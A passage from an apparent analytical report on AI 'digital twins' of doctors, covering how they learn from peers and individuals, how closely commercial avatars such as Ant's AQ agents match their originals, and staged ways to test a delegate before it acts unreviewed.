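Guan and colleagues instead modelled each expert separately. One network looks at the photograph, and 31 small outputs on top of it each predict one doctor's grade. Most doctors had graded only a small fraction of the photographs, but all the outputs could use what the shared network had learned about retinas. The researchers then learned how much weight to give each modelled doctor. A doctor whose model made unusual errors could get extra weight, because she added something that the others lacked. They scored the result against the consensus of three retina specialists,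 who had discussed each case on which they disagreed. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion had an error rate of 23.83%, and the weighted version did better. Letting the weights change from photograph to photograph did not improve the result further.

The 31 outputs are, in effect, 31 rough twins. A developer who wants a twin of one doctor could read only her output and ignore the weights. This is one way of *starting from peers and then adjusting to the principal*. Another is to train a model on everyone's decisions and then fine-tune it on hers. A simple formula shows what the adjustment does:

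estimate = (n × her rate + k × her peers' rate) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of her own decisions on record, and k sets how much evidence it takes to move the system away from her peers. When n equals k, her record and her peers' count equally. Suppose she renews for 70% of patients with an overdue kidney test, her peers renew for 30%, and k is 20. With ten of her decisions on record, the estimated chance that she would renew is (7 + 6)/30 = 43%, so a system that picks the more likely action asks for the test. With a hundred, the estimate is (70 + 6)/120 = 63%, and the system renews.

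This is usually the best compromise for personal fidelity, because the twin can draw on her peers' decisions in cases she has rarely met. But the formula doesn't distinguish good judgement from bad habits when she departs from her peers. In this example, more data about her makes the twin worse at following the practice's protocol.

### Do better doctors make better teachers?

If peers pass on their bad habits, an obvious solution is to learn only from good peers. Jonathan Chen's group at Stanford has tested this with hospital orders, such as drugs and laboratory tests. Its prototype, OrderRex, tells a doctor what others ordered for similar patients, much as an online shop recommends products. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex* says past practice may be "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob".

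The group published its comparison in 2018. According to *How should an algorithm generate recommendations for patient care?* on Stanford Medicine's Scope blog, the researchers rated doctors by comparing how many of their patients died within 30 days with the number a computer model predicted. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had unusually low patient mortality and 110 had unusually high. The researchers trained one recommender on patients of the low-mortality clinicians and another on patients of all clinicians. They then checked the suggested orders against clinical guidelines for six common reasons for admission.

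Training the recommender only on clinicians with low patient mortality did not help. Given one order that the guidelines support and one that they do not, the recommender trained on all clinicians ranked the supported order higher 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the condition. The figure was 79% to 84% for the recommender trained on low-mortality clinicians and 65% to 77% for the hospital's own order templates. Chen's explanation, reported in Scope, is that the odd behaviour of individual doctors cancels out in a large group.

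However, the recommender trained on all doctors learned from 5,230 patients, while the one trained on low-mortality doctors learned from 1,046. The comparison therefore shows that having five times as much data helped at least as much as selecting the doctors, but it doesn't show that good doctors have nothing special to teach. Mortality is also a crude way to identify good doctors, since a patient's survival depends on nurses, surgeons and luck as well as on the doctor's orders.

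A later Stanford system shows more clearly how far such predictions are from independent action. *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 57,624 patients to predict what clinicians would order in the next 24 hours. The researchers trained the network on entries from before 2011 and tested it on entries from after 2011. Clinicians actually placed 32% of the orders it suggested, against 15% of those in the hospital's templates, and both methods caught just under half of the orders that clinicians placed. This is a real improvement for a list of suggestions, but a system that placed orders itself with the same accuracy would place about two orders that clinicians would not have placed for every one that they would.

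*A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* reports that most specialists in children's hormone disorders judged the algorithm's recommended tests clinically appropriate, but that the algorithm is not accurate enough for full automation. Wang and colleagues warn that ClinicNet may be unsuitable where past orders were wrong, and still see a use for templates written by a committee.

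### Reaching the outcome the person would have reached

So far, a good copy has been one that makes the same decisions. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a different standard for someone who is absent from a group. They think that matching everything the person would say is too strict, because much of the wording makes no difference to the result. It is also too lax, because small mismatches can compound as the discussion goes on. They define *digital representation* by the value of the outcome:

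gap = |expected payoff with the person − expected payoff with the representative|

They take the largest such gap across all the group procedures and ways of valuing outcomes they consider. A perfect representative has a gap of zero, which means the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present, or one that the participants value equally.

The researchers tested the idea on discussions of British political questions in groups of three to five people. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. They then replaced the participants' critiques with ones written by language models. This caused little or no loss of payoff when the models were fine-tuned on other people's critiques, but a significant loss when they were not. However, another model estimated the payoffs, so nobody asked the participants whether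 they felt represented.

The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, which makes it easy to replace one person without changing the result. In one discussion of a wealth tax, a participant worried that rich people would leave the country. The smaller fine-tuned model's response contained only agreement with the draft and praise for its nuance, while the larger model's response included the worry.

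In medicine, the standard fits best where specialists decide together, as when several of them plan a patient's cancer treatment. Even there, it can mislead. If an absent oncologist usually agrees with her four colleagues, a twin that always agrees will produce the right outcome at nearly every meeting. But it will fail when her judgment matters most to the patient, at the meeting where she would have changed her colleagues' minds.

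The Saturday prescription involves no group, but we could treat the patient's health as the payoff. Under that standard, it sensibly wouldn't matter whether the twin chose the same brand of tablet as the doctor would have. But an improvement would count as a failure. If the doctor would have skipped a kidney test that the patient needed, a twin that asked for it would produce a different payoff and so represent the doctor badly. In a political discussion, a representative is there to express the participant's own preferences. A doctor is supposed to serve the patient's interests, so a clinical delegate should do *at least* as well for the patient as the doctor would have, and be free to do better. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulation and don't advocate using them as substitutes for human accountability.

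A representative may also copy neither the person nor her peers. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from a stored user profile were more alike than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The likely explanation is that the language model filled gaps in the profiles with its own default view, although only 33 opinions came from interviews and similarity is an indirect measure of misrepresentation. A doctor's twin built on a language model could do the same when there are few records of her decisions.

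### The case for copying nobody

A strong model's default view may be better than the doctor's. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. Several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the value of each further test against its cost. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It runs on general models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 worked best, according to DoNews' *微软AI诊断系统MAI-DxO诊断准确率达人类医生1.7倍*.

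박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 22% unaided, 36% with textbooks and internet search |
| US emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

A system that learned only to imitate those doctors would have struggled to achieve such large differences. But the doctors were generalists, and 박 notes that specialists or a team would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

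Diagnosing a patient is also different from deciding what to do next, and a study from Harvard and Beth Israel, published in *Science* in April 2026, tested both. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one of the study's real emergency cases, in which an OpenAI model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained the illness. On written cases about managing patients, the model's median score was 89%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Physicians with conventional resources scored 34%, and those who could use the older GPT-4 scored 41%. Managing patients is closer to a delegate's job than diagnosis is, and the model's score makes it hard to argue that a system must copy a particular doctor to decide well.

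Copying nobody is difficult. General models learned much of their medicine from text that people wrote, and guidelines contain their authors' judgements. Guidelines may also give conflicting advice about a patient with three diseases. Training on outcomes can mislead a system if the records omit how sick the patients were.

An outcome model can also depend on clinicians without its developers intending it. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions. In 89% of comparisons, a model using patients' basic details and first-day hospital charges ranked a patient who later died above one who survived. This performance was close to that of models using full medical records. The charges show which tests and treatments clinicians had ordered, so the model may have been detecting how worried they were. A delegate that relied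 on this signal would not have it for patients no clinician had seen yet.

### What imitation still offers, and what it inherits

One advantage of imitation is that people know what to expect. This may be why most users of DITTO, the head and neck cancer software, preferred its imitation model. If a twin handles requests as the family doctor does, her colleagues can plan around it and will notice more easily when it does something odd.

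Imitation also picks up local ways of working that no textbook contains. A practice's records may reflect which tests the local laboratory can run at the weekend, which drugs the pharmacy stocks and which specialist answers messages. Someone would have to write all of this down for a general model.

Consent is another reason to copy one expert. A doctor who has seen how her twin decides can agree to let it act in her place, within limits she chooses. Her consent is especially important if the twin will send prescriptions in her name. Pooling weakens this argument, because in unfamiliar cases her twin will act on the judgement of colleagues she has never met, who may not have agreed to take part. The doctor's consent also matters less to a patient who mainly wants the right prescription.

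The same training also teaches the system whatever is wrong with the records. Jarrett and colleagues say that their representatives carry over the biases of the people they mimic. If most peers share an error, a popular system would repeat it in many practices at once. Agreement with doctors is therefore weak evidence of safety. Old records also teach the system outdated medicine, unless someone removes the decisions that newer evidence has overturned.

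For most clinical work, then, the system should probably combine these sources. It should use guidelines and evidence about outcomes to rule out unsafe actions, even those the principal takes regularly. For the remaining decisions, it should start from what her peers do and follow her own past decisions when choosing between sound options. The Saturday patient, whose last kidney test was three years ago, would have to take the test however often his doctor used to skip it. If two drugs suited him equally well, the twin could choose the one his doctor prefers.

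## How closely do existing twins match the people they copy?

Companies publish a lot about how many people use their professional twins but very little about how closely the twins match the professionals. One of the largest collections is on Ant Group's Chinese health app AQ, also called Afu. The app launched in June 2025 with AI avatars of almost 200 well-known doctors (Chen, 2025, *Chinese Fintech Giant Ant Launches AI Health Assistant*). By November 2026 it had more than 2,000, covering about 28 specialties, according to 姚. Journalists have obtained a figure for how closely one of them, a copy of the sleep specialist Mao Hongjing, matches its original.

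### Mao Hongjing's sleep agent

Mao is deputy head of Hangzhou Seventh People's Hospital and has practised for nearly 30 years. According to Cui and Xu, the problem he wanted to solve is that patients reach him after trying several unsuitable sleeping pills, and nobody has properly looked for the depression, anxiety or sleep apnea (repeated pauses in breathing) behind their insomnia. He began working with Ant in August 2024, and the agent went live on the payment platform Alipay two months later.

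Ant trained Mao's agent on 100 hours of his conversations with patients, along with his clinical experience, medical literature and guidelines, an Ant manager told Chen. If a consultation lasts 20 minutes, that is 300 consultations, while Mao sees about 10,000 patients a year. The agent must therefore get much of its medical knowledge from the literature and Ant's general medical model, so it is only partly a copy of Mao.

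The agent asks users about their sleep and takes a medical history, which goes to Mao's workstation. Cui and Xu add that the agent can recommend a personalised treatment plan and handles follow-up cognitive behavioural therapy, while Mao makes the diagnosis and decides on the treatment. Users with noticeable symptoms can consult the real Mao online or book an appointment.

Ant describes a narrower role for its avatars, which only provide health education and do not diagnose or treat anyone, according to 姚. This is hard to reconcile with the follow-up therapy, since cognitive behavioural therapy is a standard treatment for insomnia.

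The number of users is also uncertain. In a January 2026 press release, Ant Group claimed that the agent had answered 3.68 million users within a year. Three months later, Cui and Xu put the total at "more than 1 million". Both figures could be true, but they may measure different things. By Ant's figure, the agent answers about 10,000 people a day, as many as Mao sees in a year. Checking each conversation for just one minute would take him 168 hours a day.

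### What the 78% leaves unknown

Cui and Xu report that the agent had only about 20% of Mao's clinical proficiency at launch. Its "diagnostic alignment" has since reportedly reached 78%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Proficiency suggests how good the agent's decisions are, while alignment suggests how often they match Mao's. Ant may have added more of Mao's conversations, improved the underlying medical model, or changed the test.

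The later figure seems to be an agreement rate, meaning that the agent and Mao give the same diagnosis in 78 out of 100 cases. We would need several more facts to know whether that is good.

It matters which cases Ant used and how many. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 85%, and with 1,000 cases from about 75% to 80%. It also matters what Mao saw. If he made his diagnoses from the agent's own interviews, he and the agent would both lack the answer to any question the agent didn't ask, and they could agree on the wrong diagnosis.

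We also need a baseline for the 78%. If 60% of the test patients had ordinary insomnia, a program that always gave that diagnosis would score 60%. A more useful baseline would be Ant's medical model without Mao's material. If that model scored 75%, his 100 hours of conversations would have added three percentage points, and most of the agent's accuracy would come from the general model.

The agreement rate also gives every mismatch the same weight. If Mao blames a patient's insomnia on anxiety and the agent blames it on stress, the patient may get the same advice. Missing sleep apnea is much worse, because some sleeping pills can worsen the pauses in breathing. With a 22% mismatch rate, almost all the errors could be minor, or many could be as serious as missing sleep apnea.

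Finally, how often would Mao agree with himself? The doctors in the eye-photograph study repeated their own grades only 70.7% of the time. If Mao is about that consistent, 78% is a good result. But a twin can match a doctor more often than the doctor matches himself. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and for each patient Mao would give his usual one 88% of the time. If he judged the same patient twice without remembering the first occasion, he would agree with himself at this rate:

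0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79

A twin that always gave Mao's usual diagnosis would match him 88% of the time. An agent that matched him 78% of the time would then agree with him about as often as he agrees with himself, and could still improve by ten percentage points. Comparing the agent with a colleague on the same cases would also help. If another sleep specialist at the hospital agreed with Mao on 90% of them, a patient who wanted Mao's opinion would do better to ask her than the agent.

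Emory's twin has to reach the high 90s on invented patients, so its target isn't comparable with Mao's 78%. Cui and Xu note that China has no standard way to evaluate medical agents.

The 78% measures diagnosis, which Ant says its avatars don't do, so we can infer little from it about what millions of users actually receive, such as questions about their sleep and advice on their habits. Ant's other headline number doesn't fill this gap. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of AI projects from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports a claimed diagnostic accuracy of 93% for the company's medical model, but a model could be that accurate without resembling Mao at all.

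Nearly 200 doctors have built one of Tsinghua University's doctor twins, in tests across nine hospitals, according to 姚. The developers track how often doctors adopt a twin's suggestions and how much they edit them. They report good alignment in internal tests after several hundred training cases, but give no figures and say they still need large-scale clinical data. Adoption is also an easier test than agreement, because a doctor who would have ordered a kidney test may still accept "renew" as reasonable once she sees it.

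### Duan Tao's obstetric avatar

The avatar of the Shanghai obstetrician Duan Tao learned from textbooks, cases and his social media posts, and mostly answers everyday questions. Duan told Qian (2025), in *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App*, that about 70% of patients' questions are basic ones about pregnancy and that many are repetitive. Malay Mail reports that one user consulted the avatar when she and her husband disagreed about cooking with wine during her pregnancy. Men make up 24% of the avatar's users, which Duan considers a benefit because fathers often can't attend antenatal appointments.

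According to Qian, the avatar had completed 160,000 consultations by December 2025. Malay Mail gave the same number in March 2026 but described it as patients, and 姚 gave it again in November as the number of people who had consulted the avatar. The figure is therefore probably out of date, and it may not be a count of separate people.

None of these reports gives a rate of agreement between the avatar and Duan. A test would be fairly easy to run. Duan could answer 200 real questions without seeing the avatar's replies, and other obstetricians could then judge whether the differences would matter to a patient. Any obstetrician would give the same answer to many questions, so the test should also include some on which obstetricians disagree.

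Duan told AFP, in a report carried by Malay Mail, that he worried about his reputation at first, and he still warns that AI can make things up. His worry is reasonable, because users may attribute the avatar's mistakes to him. Wang (2026) reports in *The ethics of Ant Afu* that Ant's avatars display the doctor's photograph and can hold simulated phone calls in a copy of the doctor's voice. Wang worries that users will credit the software with a doctor's authority, especially where real doctors are scarce. About 55% of the app's users live in smaller or less developed cities.

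The app refers users with complex cases to a human specialist, according to China Daily's *In China's healthcare gap, an AI doctor steps in* (2026). The article doesn't explain how the app recognises these cases.

### AQ for Doctor and JD Health

Ant developed its early avatars jointly with famous doctors. In August 2026 it launched AQ for Doctor, a platform that lets ordinary physicians create their own "AI Doctor Agent". *Ant upgrades AQ for Doctor in China health platform* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the agent interviews patients before a visit, organises their histories, answers routine questions afterwards and adds follow-up summaries to the health record. The platform had more than 300,000 verified physicians at launch, but this is not the number who have built an agent. A separate assistant searches the medical literature for the doctor and doesn't copy anyone.

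*AI如何服务患者、医生和医学* (徐, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 both assistants were running and linked to a patient app with more than 150 million users. Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, described how two doctors use the platform. A colorectal surgeon in Sichuan who performs about 600 operations a year decides when the system should ask patients about their recovery, and it has followed several hundred of them. A doctor in Ningbo has built more than ten follow-up plans for different conditions. In both cases the software carries out a plan the doctor wrote. This may be more useful than predicting what the doctor would do, and it is easier to check. Han also said that AI should not make decisions for doctors.

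JD Health, the medical arm of the online retailer JD.com, makes broader claims. Its announcement, *JD Health Introduces Groundbreaking LLM-Powered Suite* (2025), describes a doctor twin, then in beta testing, that learns from a doctor's knowledge, thought processes and communication habits. The twin educates patients, reminds them to take their medicines and supports them after treatment. A version for hospitals also takes histories, suggests diagnoses and can answer patients around the clock through what the company calls "semi-autonomous communication", though it doesn't explain which parts are autonomous. The announcement doesn't report how closely a twin matches its doctor. The 99.5% triage accuracy it gives is for a different product.

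In July 2025 JD added more than 500 specialist AI doctors modelled on real ones and planned to have over 1,000 by the end of the year. The AI doctors can help users buy medicines and supplements and book check-ups (Dao Insights, *JD.com doubles down on healthcare with 1,000 AI doctors*, 2025). JD Health earns most of its money by selling medicines and other health products (Athni, *China's AI-Enabled Consumer Health Ecosystems*, 2026). A test of one of these twins should therefore check whether it recommends more products than the doctor it copies would.

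The twins are now part of JD's "AI Hospital", whose services range from symptom checks to prescriptions, according to Caixin's *China’s JD.com Launches ‘AI Hospital’ to Bring Virtual Doctors in Patients’ Pockets* (2025). Chinese rules forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically, so a doctor rather than a twin should still be deciding what to prescribe.

### Can friends spot the copy?

Computer scientists at the University of Illinois tested a twin much more openly, although it copied one of the researchers and the task was casual conversation. *Who are you?* describes their test, the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two players. One is the target, who chats naturally, and the other pretends to be the target. They spend up to ten minutes discussing a problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, and the interrogator then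 guesses which player is the target.

The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. They then built an AI impersonator of the lead author from an archive of 434,085 messages covering about ten years, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system found the 50 most relevant pieces of the archive and put them in the language model's prompt. The researchers didn't retrain the model. Twenty of the lead author's friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, played in pairs without knowing that an AI was involved.

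| Players | Rounds | Whom the interrogator picked as real |
|---|---|---|
| A person and a friend imitating that person | 30 | The real person in 17 |
| The AI and a friend, both imitating the author | 10 | The AI in 7 |
| The author and the AI imitating him | 20 | The author in 13 |

These results are weaker than they look. Ten coin tosses give seven or more heads about 17% of the time, so the second row doesn't show that the AI was a better mimic than the friends. The third row doesn't settle whether friends can tell the author from the AI, because the 95% confidence interval for how often they would pick the real author runs from 43% to 82%. The author also had to handle two chats at once in those rounds, while a separate copy of the AI handled each one, so he may not have been at his best. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also very old now.

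The friends' comments are more informative. The AI had the author's style but overdid it, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It also differed from him in substance. When one friend called it incompetent, it didn't react, and the friend said the real author would have pushed back. Another expected the author to be more proactive. The prompt told the AI to stay on topic, which may have discouraged it from arguing.

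### Sounding like a doctor and deciding like one

A twin that sounds like the doctor it copies but never challenges a patient would be a poor copy. When a patient insists on new tablets without having the overdue kidney test, copying the doctor's willingness to refuse matters far more than copying the way she greets people.

A recognition test can easily miss this difference. In the human games, most groups judged identity from word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and how diligent or outgoing the player seemed. They rarely used values or preferences, so an impersonator could win without sharing the target's judgement.

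Style and judgement may need different methods. *Who are you?* cites another study of a personal message archive, which found that fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while systems that looked up old messages did better on opinions and preferences. It also cites Peng and colleagues, who built twins of ordinary people from more than 500 survey answers each. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The twins did only modestly better than a language model given no information about the individual. This result shows that a large amount of personal data doesn't guarantee a close match, though we can't apply the 0.20 figure to Mao's agent.

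Patients' trust in a digital twin doesn't show that it decides as the professional would. In *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), 30 plastic surgery patients at the Mayo Clinic saw an avatar of their own surgeon, made from photographs and a 15-second voice recording. A language model matched each question to one of ten topics, and the avatar played an answer that the surgical team had approved. It responded to 297 of 300 questions. All 30 patients found it trustworthy, and 87% recognised their surgeon. The study measured ease of use, trust, eeriness and likeness, but not whether the avatar would decide as the surgeon does, because the system only chose which approved answer to play.

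### Where these systems stand on the ladder

Most of these systems inform patients, take histories or follow up after treatment, and few make clinical decisions. A system's place on the ladder of autonomy depends on the task, so the table rates conversation separately from diagnosis and treatment. These ratings are estimates because the companies don't fully describe who reviews what.

| System | Talking to patients | Diagnosis and treatment |
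|---|---|---|
| Mao's agent | Rung 5: acts alone for most users | Rung 1: gives Mao a history, and he decides |
| Duan's avatar | Rung 5 | Not on the ladder: general information only |
| AQ for Doctor agents | Rung 3 if the doctor reads every follow-up summary, otherwise 4 or 5 | Rung 1 |
| JD Health's twin | Between rungs 3 and 5, depending on what "semi-autonomous" means | Rung 1: suggests diagnoses to the doctor |
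| Tsinghua's twins | Unclear | Rung 1 or 2: the doctor adopts or edits the output |
| Mayo Clinic surgeon avatar | Rung 5, but only with approved recordings | Not on the ladder |

The chat impersonator took no professional actions, so it has no rung.

The middle column matters because an agent that only talks to patients still influences who sees a doctor. If one in a hundred of the 3.68 million people who Ant says used Mao's agent in a year needed a doctor, and the agent failed to tell a tenth of them to see one, that would be 3,680 people. Someone with sleep apnea might get sensible advice about coffee and bedtimes, in Mao's voice, and never book an appointment.

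## How can a delegate be tested before it acts without review?

Suppose the family doctor wants her twin to renew blood pressure tablets at weekends without anyone checking. Her practice could test the twin in five ways, each stronger and usually more expensive than the one before: on old cases, in a blinded comparison with human decisions, in a silent trial on live cases, in a period when a human reviews every action, and in a controlled trial that measures what happens to patients.

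### Old cases

The easiest test to run uses *held-out cases*, past decisions that the developers keep out of training. The practice might train the twin on the doctor's renewals up to the end of 2025 and count how often it predicts her decisions in 2026. Splitting by date makes the test harder than picking cases at random, because drugs, guidelines and patients change, but it is closer to how the practice will use the twin.

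Held-out cases can quickly rule out a bad system, but they are much less useful where the twin and the doctor disagree. If the doctor asked for a kidney test and the twin would have renewed the prescription, the record shows how the patient did after the test, but not how he would have done after a renewal. Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, make the same point about twins of patients. A model has to reproduce what happened, but doing so doesn't establish what would have happened under another treatment.

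*Off-policy evaluation* is meant to fill this gap, and *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends it for comparing models before an expensive trial. One version uses only past patients whose clinician made the choice the system would have made, and gives more weight to those for whom that choice was unusual. If clinicians renew for 20% of patients of a certain kind, each one who got a renewal counts five times (1/0.2). An unmeasured confounder can still bias the estimate, for example if clinicians renewed only for patients who looked well.

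### Blinded comparison, and what happened in Toronto

In a blinded comparison, experts judge the system's decision and a human's side by side without knowing which is which. The system can therefore score higher than the human, which is impossible if we only count how often its decisions match the human's.

At the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues tested an algorithm that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer (*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, 2021). According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the algorithm learned from the plans of 99 past patients. For each new patient, it uses scans to find the most similar past patients and infers a plan from theirs.

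Oncologists compared a machine's treatment plan with a human's for each of 100 patients. Fifty patients had already been treated, so the choice did not affect their care. The other 50 were about to start treatment and received whichever plan the oncologist chose.

| | Treatment already over | Treatment about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan judged acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan preferred to the human one | 83% | 61% |

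With only about 50 patients in each group, the true fall in preference could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percentage points. The fall may reflect the oncologists' habits more than the quality of the plans. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, says in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) that when the two plans were about equally good, the oncologists seemed to go back to the one that looked more like their past plans. Open prejudice against machines can't explain the fall, because the oncologists didn't know which plan was the machine's in either phase. Whatever the cause, a twin that doctors like in an exercise will probably be less popular when their own patients are involved, and Purdie treats results from ideal conditions as an upper limit.

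The hospital went on to use machine plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. UHN reports that building the software took about six months and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from the company that licensed the technology.

Later studies have been mostly favourable. The Toronto group repeated the blinded comparison on 61 patients with brain tumours who were awaiting treatment. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine plans made up 34.5% of the plans on offer and 36.1% of those chosen, so the oncologists had no clear preference. The oncologists correctly identified the machine's plan about half the time, when chance would give about a third, so the blinding may not have been complete. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT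 treatment planning script* (2026), from another institution, found that the lower doses to healthy organs seen in validation continued across 1,000 consecutive patients.

ARCHERY, the largest international test, recruited more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports that a different planning system met a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cancer cases. According to ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment*, ARCHERY is an observational study that compares plans with international quality standards. Like the blinded comparisons, it measures plan quality but not whether more patients survive.

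### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, the system decides on live cases, but nobody sees or acts on its decisions. This tests it on data as they arrive in practice.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery for an obstruction. On held-out images, it scored 0.90 for ranking obstructed kidneys above the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers ran it on new patients from August to December 2020, while clinicians treated them as usual, the score fell to 0.50. At the chosen cutoff, the model flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

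The researchers first suspected that the model scored poorly because the patients were younger than those in the training data and more likely to have a blocked right kidney. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

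The twin could easily fail for an equally mundane reason, such as weekend requests coming through an app that stores blood pressure in a different field from the one the twin reads. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends using the silent phase to also measure missing data, delays, and how often the model is run on patients it was not built for.

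A silent trial can't show what happens once people act on the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) notes that such a trial can't directly show whether the AI reduces doctors' workload or reporting time. A silent trial is also a poor test of errors that compound. The warfarin twin's wrong doses would never be given, so there would be no blood tests showing their effects for it to use in choosing the next dose.

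Many silent trials are also less informative than they could be. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic. The review found no formal guidelines for running silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

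### Comparing the system with the disease

Comparing the twin's decisions with the on-call doctor's is an imperfect test, because she may be wrong. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) used a much better standard to test IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist.

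The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The researchers froze the software before the trial began and scored it against grades from a specialist centre in Wisconsin, not against the clinics' doctors. The centre graded separate, wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of each retina, taken by expert photographers.

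The system caught 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of these people it caught) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of the others it correctly cleared) was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets set in advance, which were 85% and 82.5%. Forty participants had no complete grade from Wisconsin. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

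An almost identical system had scored 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues think one reason for the difference is that the laboratory experts had graded the same photographs as the system. If a patient had swelling in the retina that the photograph didn't show, both would miss it, and this would count as agreement. The clinic staff's photographs were probably also worse, and the trial's patients less selected.

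The independent standard also kept doctors' errors from counting against the system. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught, on average, 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease, respectively, as measured on the same grading scale. A trial that scored the system on its agreement with such doctors would have counted many of its correct detections as mistakes.

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to be authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer says that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). The 2018 trial didn't measure whether patients kept their sight or whether more people got screened. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, measured screening uptake. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) reports that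 autonomous screening raised the completion rate in that trial to 100% among young people with diabetes. Competitors have run similar trials, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of one competing system, AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients.

Prescription renewals have no equivalent of the Wisconsin grading centre, but the practice could set up a fairly similar check. A pharmacist and two doctors from outside the practice could review each patient's full record, including blood tests taken after the decision, and judge whether a renewal was safe. They would not know what the twin or the on-call doctor had chosen.

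### Acting with every case reviewed

The next test is to let the twin act while a human checks every decision just before or soon after it takes effect. Utah used this kind of staged review when it let an AI renew prescriptions. The practice can now see outcomes it couldn't see in a silent trial, such as whether the pharmacy rejects the twin's prescriptions and the results of the patient's next blood test.

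Test results are easy to misread when they include a human's corrections. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Groningen accepted all 78 throat cancer plans made with a deep-learning system over 28 months. But a human planner first spent about two hours adjusting each plan, so the 100% acceptance rate reflects the work of both the model and the planner. Before the adjustments, 61 of the 78 plans met the dose goal for the lymph node areas, and afterwards 69 did. Van Bruggen and colleagues still think the unadjusted plans could be good enough for many patients, since the adjustments barely changed the predicted side effects.

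The Groningen team also had a planner make a fully manual plan for every fifth patient, for a blinded comparison. Doctors tend to accept what they are shown, so the number of corrections will underestimate the number of errors. To find out by how much, the practice should likewise have a second doctor decide every fifth request without seeing the twin's answer.

### Measuring what happens to patients

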